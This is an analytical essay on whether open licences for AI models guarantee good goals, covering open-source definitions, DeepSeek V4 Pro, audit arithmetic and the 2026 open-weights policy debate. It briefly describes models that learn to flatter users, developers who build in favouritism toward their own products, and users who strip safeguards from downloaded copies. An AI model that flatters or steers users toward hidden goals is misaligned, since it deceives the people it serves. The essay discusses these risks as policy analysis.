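# Open licences and harmful goals in AI: what openness does and does not guarantee

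## What an open licence grants

An open licence gives anyone legal permission to use, study, modify and share a work for any purpose. Programmers devised such licences for software in the 1980s and 1990s, and developers of artificial intelligence now release many of their models under the same terms. Because these terms govern only what people may do with a model, an openly licensed model can still help someone commit fraud or steer its users towards goals they did not choose. How far openness guards against such harms depends first on what the licence grants.

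Copyright law lets a program's author, or the author's employer, decide who may copy and alter it. The rights holder uses a licence to give other people permission, but keeps ownership. As Perens (1999) notes in *The Open Source Definition*, the programs on a Linux disk still belong to their copyright holders, and the person with the disk has only the rights granted by the licence and by fair use. Every licence he reviews also disclaims all warranties, so an openly licensed program comes with no promise about how it will behave. Perens thinks this is reasonable because people who give software away earn too little from it to pay for liability insurance.

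### The four freedoms

The usual list of what an open licence must allow comes from Richard Stallman, who started the free software movement in 1983. Stallman, in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, numbers the freedoms from zero:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as you wish, for whatever purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study the program's source code (the text that programmers write and read) and change it.
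- Freedom 2: to make and distribute exact copies.
- Freedom 3: to make and distribute copies of your modified versions.

Freedoms 0 and 1 give each user control over their own copy. Freedoms 2 and 3 let users exercise control as a group, so people who cannot program can benefit from repairs made by those who can. If any of the four is missing, Stallman argues, the developer controls the program and, through it, its users. He regards this power as unjust in itself and as a constant temptation to spy on users or restrict them. His argument is about power between developers and users, and it offers no protection to a third person if a user turns the program against them.

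### Clause 6

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that approves open-source licences, applies ten tests to a licence. Clause 5 bars discrimination against persons or groups. Clause 6 bars restrictions on using the program in a specific field of endeavour, and gives business and genetic research as examples. The organisation's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that Clause 6 is meant to prevent licence terms that would keep companies out.

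Perens, who wrote the guidelines the definition derives from, gives a broader reason. The University of California, Berkeley, once licensed an electronic design program on the condition that the South African police not use it. He calls the sentiment laudable, but after apartheid ended, people who had acquired the program under that licence still had to attach the same ban to every version they derived from it. He wants software to be equally usable by an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion organisation, and would leave such disputes to Congress.

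By design, an open licence cannot exclude harmful purposes. A licence that banned mass surveillance would fail clause 6 of the Open Source Definition. Developers who want such a ban have to use a behavioural-use licence instead, which permits sharing but forbids listed uses.

An open licence does not make harmful use lawful. Some software authors worried that criminals would add Trojan horses, hidden functions that defeat a computer's security, to their programs. Perens answers that criminal law already covers this and that every licence operates within the wider body of law. Freedom 0 removes only the copyright holder's objection. But if criminal law has a gap or the police cannot find the culprit, an open licence provides no further protection.

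### The parts of an AI system

With ordinary software, whoever has the source code has nearly everything. An AI system has more parts, and a developer can open or close each separately.

The model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a trained model turns inputs into outputs. The training data are the texts, images or other examples from which the training process derived those numbers. Some code prepares the data and trains the model, and other code runs the trained model, which is called inference. The system prompt and operating records exist only once someone puts the model to use. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator places before each conversation, and the operating records are logs of what people asked and what the system did in reply. A company can publish some of these parts without the others, such as its weights without its data, or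 its system prompt without its weights. In a closed model, the weights stay with the developer and other people use the model through a service.

It is unclear which part of a language model corresponds to source code. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts a language model with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel as text that others can read and that anyone can use to rebuild the working program. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, often in ways that its developers can neither predict nor explain, and they struggle to repeat the process reliably. The weights look much like Stallman's description of a program in executable form, as numbers that a computer runs efficiently but a person can hardly understand. The likeness is imperfect because developers do modify weights directly, by fine-tuning,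 which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They need neither the original data nor any understanding of the individual numbers to do this.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative adopted the Open Source AI Definition. It carries over the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and requires that developers be given what they would want in order to modify it: the weights and other parameters; the complete source code for training and running the system; and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Initiative takes no position on whether weights can be copyrighted, but it requires legal terms that make them freely available.

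The definition has no safety or ethics requirements, and the Initiative treats responsible development as a separate discussion. Volunteers tested existing models against the criteria. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, and all but T5 came from research groups. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and X's Grok failed because parts were missing or their legal terms did not meet the criteria.

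### The dispute over training data

The definition requires developers to release with the system only the training data that anyone may copy and reshare. They must say where to get data that can only be viewed online or that a third party provides, perhaps for a fee. For data they cannot share, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough. A hospital could use that description to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

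The Initiative's defence is mostly legal. Laws that permit training on a text often do not permit sharing it, and the meaning of "public domain" varies by country. The Initiative believes a rule requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It also says the volunteers who helped with the drafting judged the training and data-processing code more important than the data for modifying a system.

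Cassel (2024) reports in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* that at least 20 organisations, including Mozilla and Suse, had endorsed the definition by December 2024. The objections came from within the software freedom movement. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, argues that without stronger duties to disclose and license training sets, the public cannot reproduce the scientific process that produced the system. He accuses the Open Source Initiative of shaping the definition around what existing systems could meet, to the benefit of companies that wanted the label. His criticism has some merit. A year later, the Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) presented OLMo as a model trained entirely on open datasets, so at least one model would have met a stricter definition. Kühn calls fully public, freely licensed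 training data the ideal, but says he does not yet know whether anything less can respect users' rights, and expects the question to take a decade to settle.

Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, considered a stricter rule in April 2025. Its proposed *General Resolution* (2025) would have classed a model released without its original training data or program as non-free, even under a free licence. Eight developers seconded the proposal, but the proposer then withdrew it.

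The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, also wants the data. In its 2025 slides at FOSDEM, a European free-software conference, the Foundation described its position as a work in progress: training data should be free, and users should be able to retrain a system from scratch. In a statement that FOSS Force (2025) quotes, the Foundation said it would call a diagnostic system with withheld patient data nonfree, but granted that using it could be "ethically excusable". A contributor to *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, took this as a sign that the two bodies nearly agree. They may agree on the use of such a system, but they disagree on what to call it. By April 2026 the Foundation was listing complete training inputs among the things users need, as Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which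 Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree* reported. The practical difference is that a person who has only a description of the data must take the developer's word that it is accurate.

### Grading a release

The Initiative treats a system as either open source or not. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) keeps a yes-or-no test for licences and adds a grade for how much the developer has released. It uses "openness" for the licence and "completeness" for the share of 17 components (code, data and documents) released with the model. Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights and documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing. Class I adds the datasets, the preprocessing code, intermediate versions of the weights and a full research paper. A release does not qualify for a class if any component required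 for that class has a restrictive licence.

| Part of the system | Open Source AI Definition | Model Openness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Required | Class III |
| Description of the training data | Required, in detail | Class III, as a summary "data card" |
| Training and inference code | Required | Class II |
| Training data | Required where the developer may lawfully share it | Class I |
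| System prompt | Not named | Not named |
| Operating records | Not named | Not named |

A Class III model may lack the training code, so it can fail the Initiative's definition. The bottom two rows matter more here. Both standards cover how a model is made, but not how an operator runs it. White and colleagues complain that developers rarely disclose whether they alter or filter prompts and outputs, but no component in their framework would fix this.

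The framework is also meant to counter open-washing, the practice of calling a system open while withholding what people need to scrutinise or reuse it. A company can do this by attaching licence restrictions to a model it advertises as open source, or by releasing little besides the weights. The Initiative complained in 2025 that many people still say "open source AI" when they mean only that the weights are available. The accurate term for a model with downloadable weights is "open-weight model", whether or not its developer publishes the data and code. The confusion also has legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for open-source systems.

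A model does not count as open if its licence tries to forbid harmful uses. White and colleagues classify BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration, as merely "source-available" because its licence restricts use, while GPT-J, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, counts as open. The Open Source Initiative reaches much the same view of BLOOM, which it thinks would probably qualify with different legal terms.

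### An example: DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models on 24 April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. A newer version of the larger model, V4 Pro, appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 13 August and supersedes the preview, according to NVIDIA (2026). The licence is MIT, which permits practically anything as long as the recipient keeps the copyright notice and licence terms with the copy.

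A downloader gets the weights, which are the expensive part. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* also describes a folder of inference code, with a tool for converting the weights and a demonstration chat program. The commands in DeepSeek's repository start a server on the downloader's own machine, so prompts need not reach the company. A model card describes the model's uses and test results, and the preview came with a technical report. For the smaller V4 Flash, DeepSeek also offers a "base" version, which has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant.

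Release pages advertise what they contain, so it is harder to list what the downloader does not get. The licence covers "this repository and the model weights", according to DeepSeek's model card. White and colleagues found that most developers keep back their pretraining data and the human feedback they collect, and nothing in the card's wording suggests that DeepSeek is an exception. NVIDIA's page on V4 Pro outlines the later training but leaves out what the scoring rules used in it rewarded. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for different domains, using example answers and then reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards better outputs. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the experts could do.

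The licence also does not cover the system prompt or operating records of DeepSeek's hosted service. DeepSeek's platform terms apply to people who use V4 through that service, and NVIDIA's terms apply to people who try V4 Pro on NVIDIA's. Using either service does not give them a copy of the weights, and the MIT licence gives them no way to learn what instructions the host has placed ahead of their questions.

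DeepSeek calls V4 Pro an open-source model. To meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, the company would have to supply the training code and information about the training data as well as the licence. If this is open-washing, it is a mild case, because the licence is unrestricted and the model card states which parts it covers.

### Where a harmful goal comes from

A harmful goal here means a harmful outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the system wants anything. Such a goal can come from three sources, and people who argue about open models often have different ones in mind.

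A developer may build a harmful goal into an AI system. Stallman's main complaint against closed software is about deliberate harm of this kind, and he cites a directory of around 600 malicious functions that companies had built into their products by April 2023. A language model's developer can do this more subtly, for example by choosing training examples that favour its own products or writing a system prompt that does the same.

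Training may produce a harmful goal that nobody intended, because it strengthens whatever the scoring rule rewards. If the people who rate answers prefer flattery, the model will learn to flatter, and everyone else may notice before its developer does.

A harmful goal may also come from a user, which includes a company that builds a product on somebody else's model as well as a private person with a downloaded copy. Either can instruct the model to commit fraud, or fine-tune it for that purpose, and the original developer may be blameless. The authors whom Perens set out to reassure feared this kind of misuse.

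These sources can overlap. A developer that learns its training rewards flattery and releases the model anyway has arguably adopted that goal as its own. The distinction still matters because openness bears on each source differently. For example, reading everything the developer published will not reveal a goal that a user added after downloading the model.

### What may be legitimate

Legitimacy is the right to exercise power over people, which is separate from how good the results are. A kind dictator may govern well and still have no right to govern. When people call an open AI system legitimate, they may mean the model, the developer's power over it, or a particular deployment.

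Calling the model legitimate means that people made and released it rightfully. Kühn raises a doubt about legitimacy when he asks where the painters, novelists and musicians were while the Initiative drafted its definition, since models train on their work.

A company that runs a closed model can change the model's behaviour overnight for everyone who depends on it. A developer who publishes the weights gives up much of that power. White and colleagues count the inability to withdraw access and the inability to monitor use among the distinctive properties of open models, and list both as sources of benefit and risk.

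A deployment is an organisation's use of a model on particular people. Stallman observes that whoever runs a server controls the computing done on it, even if all its software is free. He holds that public agencies must keep control of their own computing for the sake of the public. Suppose a benefits office follows this advice, downloads V4 Pro, and runs it on its own machines to rank claims. The office has all four freedoms, but the claimants have none because they never received a copy. They may have no way to find out what instructions the office gave the model or why it ranked their claims as it did.

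## The argument that an open licence is no evidence of good goals

A benefits office that downloads V4 Pro receives a generous licence along with the weights. Someone on its staff might find the licence reassuring, on the thought that a company with bad intentions would hardly give its model away. The argument against taking comfort from the licence has five steps:

1. A licence governs what recipients may do with a model.
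2. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, on the input it receives (including any system prompt), and on the software that runs it, such as filters and the setting for how much chance enters into each answer.
3. A developer can issue the same weights under two different licences. With the same input and software, both copies give each possible answer with the same probability.
4. If one copy steers people towards a harmful outcome, the other therefore does so too.
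5. So the licence alone cannot guarantee that a model's goals are good.

Lawfare pointed out in 2024 that the licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 excludes any company with more than 700 million monthly users, which conflicts with Clause 5 of the Open Source Definition. Removing that term would bring the model closer to counting as open source without changing how it answers any question.

The argument applies equally to proprietary licences. It concerns how a fixed copy of a model responds to a fixed input. An open licence can still affect which versions are in circulation over time, because it lets people fine-tune the weights. A behavioural-use licence may deter some users from making harmful requests, but it does not change how the model would respond to those requests.

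### The case against exemptions for open models

Many developers nonetheless treat openness as a credential, and some ask courts and legislators to do the same. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025, revised 2026) argues that open-source generative AI should meet the same legal and ethical standards as closed systems. His main example is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that makes OLMo. He was Ai2's in-house counsel until January 2025. He says he is not arguing for closed models and sees nothing inherently wrong with open ones.

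His subject is the developer's conduct more than the model's goals. Whether a model was trained on pirated books or lawful data does not determine whether it will manipulate or otherwise harm people. But he attacks the same habit of treating openness as an answer to questions it leaves unanswered.

Advocates of exemptions often equate open release with scientific research, which many laws favour. Atkinson counts 30 uses of the word "research" in Ai2's submission to the US Copyright Office. Yet Ai2's licences allow commercial use, when it could have restricted its work to non-commercial research. Atkinson also doubts that scientists account for the billion-plus downloads of Meta's Llama models. He sees a loophole in privacy law as well. European and Californian privacy laws make allowances for research, and California's does not apply to non-profits at all. If a non-profit gathers data under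 these exemptions and then publishes it for any use, a company can download data it could not lawfully have gathered itself.

Developers also defend their training data as "publicly available". Atkinson replies that people who put their work online to earn money or a reputation have not given up their rights in it, and that Meta has stretched the phrase to cover books on pirate sites. An open licence can obscure the problem. He describes how researchers from more than 20 institutions took 240 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text scraped from the web and released it under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that permits any use with attribution. The text still contained any work its owners had not agreed to share. Changing a model's licence likewise leaves its goals unchanged.

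Supporters say that open models reduce the power of a few large companies. Shawn Presser, who created Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 pirated books, told *Wired* that without it only billion-dollar corporations could build language models. Atkinson answers that Books3 appeared in October 2020 and that a handful of rich companies still dominated nearly five years later, because they own the computing power, the data and the routes to customers. He points out that Microsoft's valuation rose from $1.7 trillion in the third quarter of 2022 to $3.66 trillion in November 2025, while Hugging Face's went from $2.2 billion to $4.5 billion. The comparison is weak evidence, because both valuations roughly doubled, Microsoft sells much besides AI, and nobody knows how concentrated the market would be if developers had released no open models.

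He is more persuasive when he questions the claim that open release "democratises" AI. He says openness is necessary for that, but people also need computing power, money, skills and a say in what developers build. He estimates that probably fewer than 100,000 people worldwide have the expertise to use these releases, or the means to acquire it. The figure is a guess, since he multiplied a published estimate by five, but his point would hold even if the number were much larger. Being able to download V4 Pro gives the claimants at the benefits office no say over it.

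Supporters argue that each open release helps the environment because it saves other people the energy of training their own model. Atkinson replies that millions of people then run copies on inefficient hardware, and nobody adds up the electricity. He thinks the net result is almost certainly worse. However, the emissions he cites (about 70 tons of carbon dioxide for a small OLMo model and 420 for a small Llama model) come from training. His argument depends on the emissions from running the models, for which he has no comparable measurements.

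He answers the claim that openness drives innovation by crediting most major advances to closed developers, who can afford them. He adds that an innovation need not be progress, and gives asbestos and lead paint as examples. Supporters also expect open research to make models safer. He replies that the same research helps people who want to misuse the models, that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy, and that the developer cannot recall it. In these passages he relies mostly on reasoning about incentives, and he is kinder to closed companies than his disclaimer suggests. But some weak arguments don't defeat his case, because he puts the burden of proof on those who want an exemption. He only has to show that they haven't proved openness is clearly better.

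The European Union's AI Act gives some weight to an open licence, but least for the systems that legislators consider most dangerous. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) explains that the Act exempts openly licensed systems unless they are high-risk, and that developers of general-purpose models get only partial relief, which they lose if the model poses a systemic risk. Atkinson notes that open developers may skip some technical documentation but must still summarise their training content and have a copyright policy.

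The legal scholar Choi goes further in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, arguing that liability for harm should not depend on openness. He compares special treatment for open-source developers to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from being sued for the harm they did.

Atkinson would allow one exemption, for real research. To qualify, an institution would have to be a non-profit, work mainly on science rather than products, release its work only for non-commercial use under share-alike terms, and restrict access to verified researchers at non-profit universities or people working under their direction. No model under an open licence could meet these conditions.

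### Openness as a signal of intent

A good reply to this argument is that an open licence may be evidence of good goals even if it guarantees nothing. A developer who has built a harmful aim into a model has reason to fear outsiders who hold the weights, because they can test the model for as long as they like without permission, and the developer cannot take the copies back. If such developers tend to keep their models closed, an open release should make people somewhat more confident in a model.

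How much more confident depends on how often each kind of developer chooses open release. The numbers that follow are invented, and serve only to show how the reasoning works. Suppose there are 1,000 models and 50 of them (5%) carry a harmful built-in aim. Developers release 60% of the 950 sound models openly, which makes 570, and 50% of the harmful ones, which makes 25. Of the 595 open models, 25 are harmful. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

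P(harmful, given open) = (0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.025 / 0.595 ≈ 4.2%

On these assumptions, openness is weak evidence of good goals. The chance that a model has harmful goals is 5% overall, 4.2% if the model is open, and 6.2% (25 in 405) if it is closed.

Now suppose that developers with something to hide know that openness earns trust, and release 90% of the harmful models openly. There are then 45 harmful models among 615 open ones, or 7.3%. An open licence is now a reason for suspicion, because it raises the chance that a model is harmful above the original 5%. If developers release harmful models openly at the same 60% rate as sound ones, openness is no evidence either way and the chance stays at 5%.

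The reply therefore works only if developers with something to hide fear scrutiny more than they value the rewards of looking trustworthy. Those rewards are considerable, and they are available to honest and dishonest developers alike. Atkinson lists goodwill, easier recruitment, free improvements from outside programmers and lighter regulation. In 2025 OpenAI released an open model, GPT-OSS, and two days later the closed GPT-5. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the open release partly because the model was less advanced than the best closed ones. The company's intentions can hardly have changed in two days, yet a buyer who judged them by the licence would have reached a different conclusion after each release.

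*Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, suggests that some businesses can use open-weight models from Meta or Mistral because of the maker's reputation, the regulation it is under, and the number of other users who might notice a fault. An unknown developer could use the same licence but would offer none of these assurances.

People with bad intentions have also worked in the open on purpose. *Open Does Not Mean True* (Codex Americana, 2026), an unsigned essay about openness as a trust signal, retells the case of xz Utils, a compression program included in nearly every version of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions for two to three years, until the program's overworked maintainer shared control of it. Jia Tan then hid a backdoor into other people's servers in the packaged release files, outside the public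 source code that reviewers would normally read. One case does not show how common this is, but it does show that a patient attacker may see openness as an opportunity.

An AI developer can hide a harmful goal behind an open licence by leaving the most revealing parts out of the release. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) makes the general point that open weights do not ensure accountability when other important parts stay closed. A developer who trained a model to favour its own products could publish the weights under the MIT licence and keep the training examples private.

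The reply also covers only harmful aims that the developer knows about. A developer who never noticed that its model had learned to flatter people had nothing to hide, so it would have made the same decision about release as if the model had not learned this. That decision is also not evidence about any goal that a user added later.

### What a clean audit adds

Suppose auditors test the open models in the first version of the example, and 80% of the harmful models fail but none of the harmless ones do. Twenty of the 25 harmful models fail, and 575 models pass, including five harmful ones. A model that has passed therefore has a 0.9% chance of being harmful.

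| Share of harmful models that developers release openly | Chance that an open model is harmful | Chance after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.3% | 1.6% |

The audit result changes the odds of harm far more than the licence does. Openness multiplies the odds by five-sixths in the first row and by one and a half in the last, while a clean audit divides them by five in every row. A buyer who has the audit result can also worry less about the developer's motives for releasing the model, since the last column varies by less than one percentage point.

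These figures depend on how good the audit is. If the auditors caught only 10% of harmful models, a clean result would lower the chance of harm from 4.2% to 3.8%, which is hardly worth paying for. If they instead wrongly failed 5% of sound models, a clean result would still leave a chance of about 0.9%, but more than half of the models that failed would be sound. Real audits of language models may be much more or less accurate than these examples assume.

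Auditors can test closed models too, if the developer lets them. In the first version of the example, a closed model that passed the same audit would have a 1.3% chance of being harmful, well below the 4.2% for an untested open model. But a closed developer chooses its auditors and sets their terms, whereas anyone with enough skill and computing power can examine open weights and publish the results. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) bases much of its case for open release on this, arguing that open models let the largest number of people help find and reduce harms.

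The licence makes some difference here, apart from the release of the weights. Meta's licence for Llama 4 forbids users to bypass the model's safety measures, and Atkinson reads this as a ban even for scientific research. An open licence has no such term, so a researcher can attack a model's safeguards and report the results without breaching the licence.

Even so, people may be allowed to check something and never do so. Codex Americana recounts that the Heartbleed flaw sat for about two years in OpenSSL, an open security library that much of the internet relied on. The essay also describes a case in which somebody did check. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth collapses once public debt passes 90% of national income. They later shared their spreadsheet, but it remained wrong until Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin went through it and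 found that a coding error had dropped several countries from a key average. When they corrected this and some disputed choices of data and weighting, most of the collapse disappeared.

Openness matters mainly because it permits checking, and good checking would also make openness a better signal of good intent. If auditors rarely find harmful aims, a developer hiding one risks little by releasing openly and may as well do so to gain trust, as in the last row of the table. If auditors usually find such aims, open release becomes risky for that developer but stays low-risk for an honest one. Openness would then be real evidence of good intent, because dishonest developers would avoid it.

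An audit may show that a model favours its developer's products without showing that anyone intended it to. Codex Americana argues that outsiders cannot settle a creator's intent, however much material the creator publishes. But testing can show how the model behaves, which is usually the more urgent question for the people it steers.

### The opposite mistake

Inferring bad goals from an open licence would be equally wrong. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that open models tended to be less trustworthy than closed ones. Those models are now more than two years old, and a general tendency among them is weak evidence about any particular model today. Nor does it prove intent, since a developer with good motives but less money for safety training could produce the same result. Withdrawing the licences would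 not have improved any of those models, because their weights would have stayed the same.

The risk of misuse can also lead people to suspect the model itself. When Atkinson complains that developers lose control of a model once someone has downloaded it, he is describing what strangers may do with it later. That risk exists even if the model has excellent goals.

The invented numbers are not good evidence for preferring closed models either. If developers released 90% of harmful models openly, only 1.3% of closed models would be harmful, and a cautious buyer with no audits would do better to choose a closed one. But this conclusion depends entirely on the 90%. Without real figures for how often developers release harmful models openly, the buyer cannot tell whether an open licence should raise or lower suspicion, and would learn more from testing the model.

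Lawmakers can make the same mistake. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* accepts that open models will cause some harm that nobody can prevent, but recommends regulating improper use and leaving open development unrestricted. AI Frontiers also objects to holding open models back over speculative risks. Even if one rejects both policies, a rule against open release would be a poor way to catch developers with harmful aims, because they could keep the weights private and offer the same model as a closed service. Choi defends the principle that liability should not depend on openness, which would also stop a court from holding an open licence against a developer.

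## The case that openness protects users and the public

The best arguments for open models allow for a developer that has bad aims, makes mistakes or shuts down, and concern what other people can then do about it. Customers of a closed model can complain or leave, while someone who holds the weights can also test the model, change it, share the changed copy or keep running the old one. Supporters defend these abilities for several reasons, each concerned with protecting different people.

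### Control as something owed to users

The free-software argument rests on users' freedom, not on results. Stallman holds that people should control the programs they use to carry out the activities of their lives, because otherwise they do not fully control their lives. He thinks the claim is stronger when the activity is more important. When people ask him about the advantages of free software, he answers that "advantages" is too weak a word for a matter of freedom. On this view, a closed program wrongs its users even if it works perfectly and never spies on them.

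Stallman thinks a developer may keep a program for private use, but wrongs people by giving them a copy without the freedoms. In his view, an AI company that sells access to its servers instead of handing out copies commits the same injustice, because the operator of a server controls the computing done on it. By his reasoning, a person who uses V4 Pro on DeepSeek's servers has no more control over it than a ChatGPT user has over ChatGPT.

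In *Software Freedom as Civic Care*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argues that the serious moral question about a system is whether the people who inherit it can still fix it. Tang spent six years working on Apple's voice assistant, Siri, with engineers who cared a great deal about whether it understood a grandmother in Taipei. But if Siri misunderstood her, neither she nor anyone she trusted could correct it. She could only complain and hope for a better release.

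Tang also gives an example from family life. Tang's father used to ask ChatGPT about his medical needs, and the longer he talked to it, the more fantastical its suggested treatments became. The family moved him to an assistant they set up in a group chat, where Tang and other relatives can follow what he asks. This assistant also failed several times, but the family could repair it. The father did none of the repairs, which suggests that control over a system can help even someone who cannot program. This is only one family's experience, however, and few families include someone who has maintained over a hundred software projects. Tang adds that a model running at home is still a closed system if a vendor pushes updates on its own schedule and the users cannot steer the model.

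The free-software argument therefore applies to people who hold a copy and people who can rely on a copy-holder to act for them. Its most doubtful step is the claim that a lack of control is unjust even when people knowingly accept it. Plenty of people would rather pay a company to run a model than look after one themselves, and Stallman has to say that they wrong themselves. A more modest claim, that people should have an open option, would be a reason not to ban open models but not a reason to condemn anyone for selling a closed one.

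### Many eyes

The many-eyes argument does depend on results. If anyone may examine a system, more people will, and together they are more likely to find its faults. Suppose that each examiner has an independent chance *p* of finding a particular fault. The chance that at least one of *n* examiners finds it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In an invented example where *p* is 1%, five examiners inside a closed company have about a 5% chance of finding the fault, while 300 outsiders have about a 95% chance. But if all 300 outsiders run the same standard test, their chances are not independent, and they may do little better than one person. If the fault is somewhere none of them can detect it, *p* is zero and adding examiners doesn't help.

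The backdoor in xz Utils shows both the strength and the weakness of the argument. In March 2024 Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were taking about half a second longer than expected. As Audrey Tang tells it, he worked back through the project's history until he found the change responsible, before the backdoor had reached the stable versions of Linux. He didn't need anyone's permission to look, but he found the backdoor only because it slowed his logins. The attacker had put malicious material in a binary test file, which contains machine data rather than readable text, and nobody had read it.

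Model weights are more like that test file than like source code, so examiners have to test a model's behaviour or look for patterns in its internal workings. The many-eyes argument applies to AI only to the extent that these methods can replace reading source code.

More examiners also produce more false alarms. Audrey Tang describes how Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program with over 20 billion installations, received a formal demand for a written response to a nonexistent security flaw that an automated scanner had reported. He answered it anyway. Even when a report is correct, somebody has to act on it. A closed provider can fix a fault for all its customers at once, if it chooses to. Anyone who fixes an open model can publish the corrected version, but each operator then has to install it.

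If operators install the corrections, the many-eyes argument applies to everyone a model affects, including people who never use it. A researcher who finds that V4 Pro ranks some groups of claimants unfairly could help claimants who have never heard of the model. The free-software argument applies to fewer people, since those claimants get no direct benefit from software freedom.

### The July 2026 letter

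Much of the technology industry endorsed the many-eyes argument in July 2026, when the United States government was considering restrictions on open models. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the release rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. On 22 July more than 200 startups wrote to the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

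A second letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", followed on 24 July. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) connects it to a report that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of open models. The version in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, though both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was not among them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a warning about misuse, which Willison (2026) describes in *Open letters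 about AI development*.

On safety, the signatories argue that closed models can be breached, be misused or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Open weights allow a broad community to examine a model's behaviour, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The signatories also think defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. On concentration, the signatories argue that if everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure can affect many users at once. They also think this reliance reduces competition and gives a handful of companies control of essential technology.

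The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer control them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories consider a ban the wrong response. They ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They want protections based on demonstrated harms, not on the assumption that closed systems are safer.

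The signatories offer no measurements to support these claims, and they rely heavily on the history of open-source software, which is more mixed than they suggest. Their argument also calls for releasing training data and code, which would let outsiders examine a model far better, but the letter defends only downloadable weights. Many signatories also have money at stake. Shepard points out that wider use of open models could raise chip sales for companies such as Nvidia, and Axios suggests that a company's source of income helps to predict its position. OpenAI's position is less clear. When journalists asked its president, Greg Brockman, about a ban the day before the letter appeared, he repeated that the company believes in access but did not oppose a ban outright, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Self-interest does not make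 the signatories' arguments wrong, but their 270 signatures add little evidence for them.

The letter's position differs greatly from Stallman's. Three days after it appeared, Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open models and said the world needs both open and closed ones, whereas Stallman would not accept closed models.

### Dependence on a few providers

Two episodes in 2026 make the concentration argument easier to assess, because they showed customers what can happen when they depend on a closed model.

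On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*, so Americans lost access even though the order did not apply to them. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day.

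Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model in this way. The government might have banned its use, but it would have had to find the copies to enforce the ban. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether the government was right to act. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later wrote that Anthropic had taken steps to address the risks of the two models. If those risks were serious, switching the models off protected the public, but if the order was a misunderstanding, as Anthropic maintained, customers lost the models for more than two weeks without any benefit.

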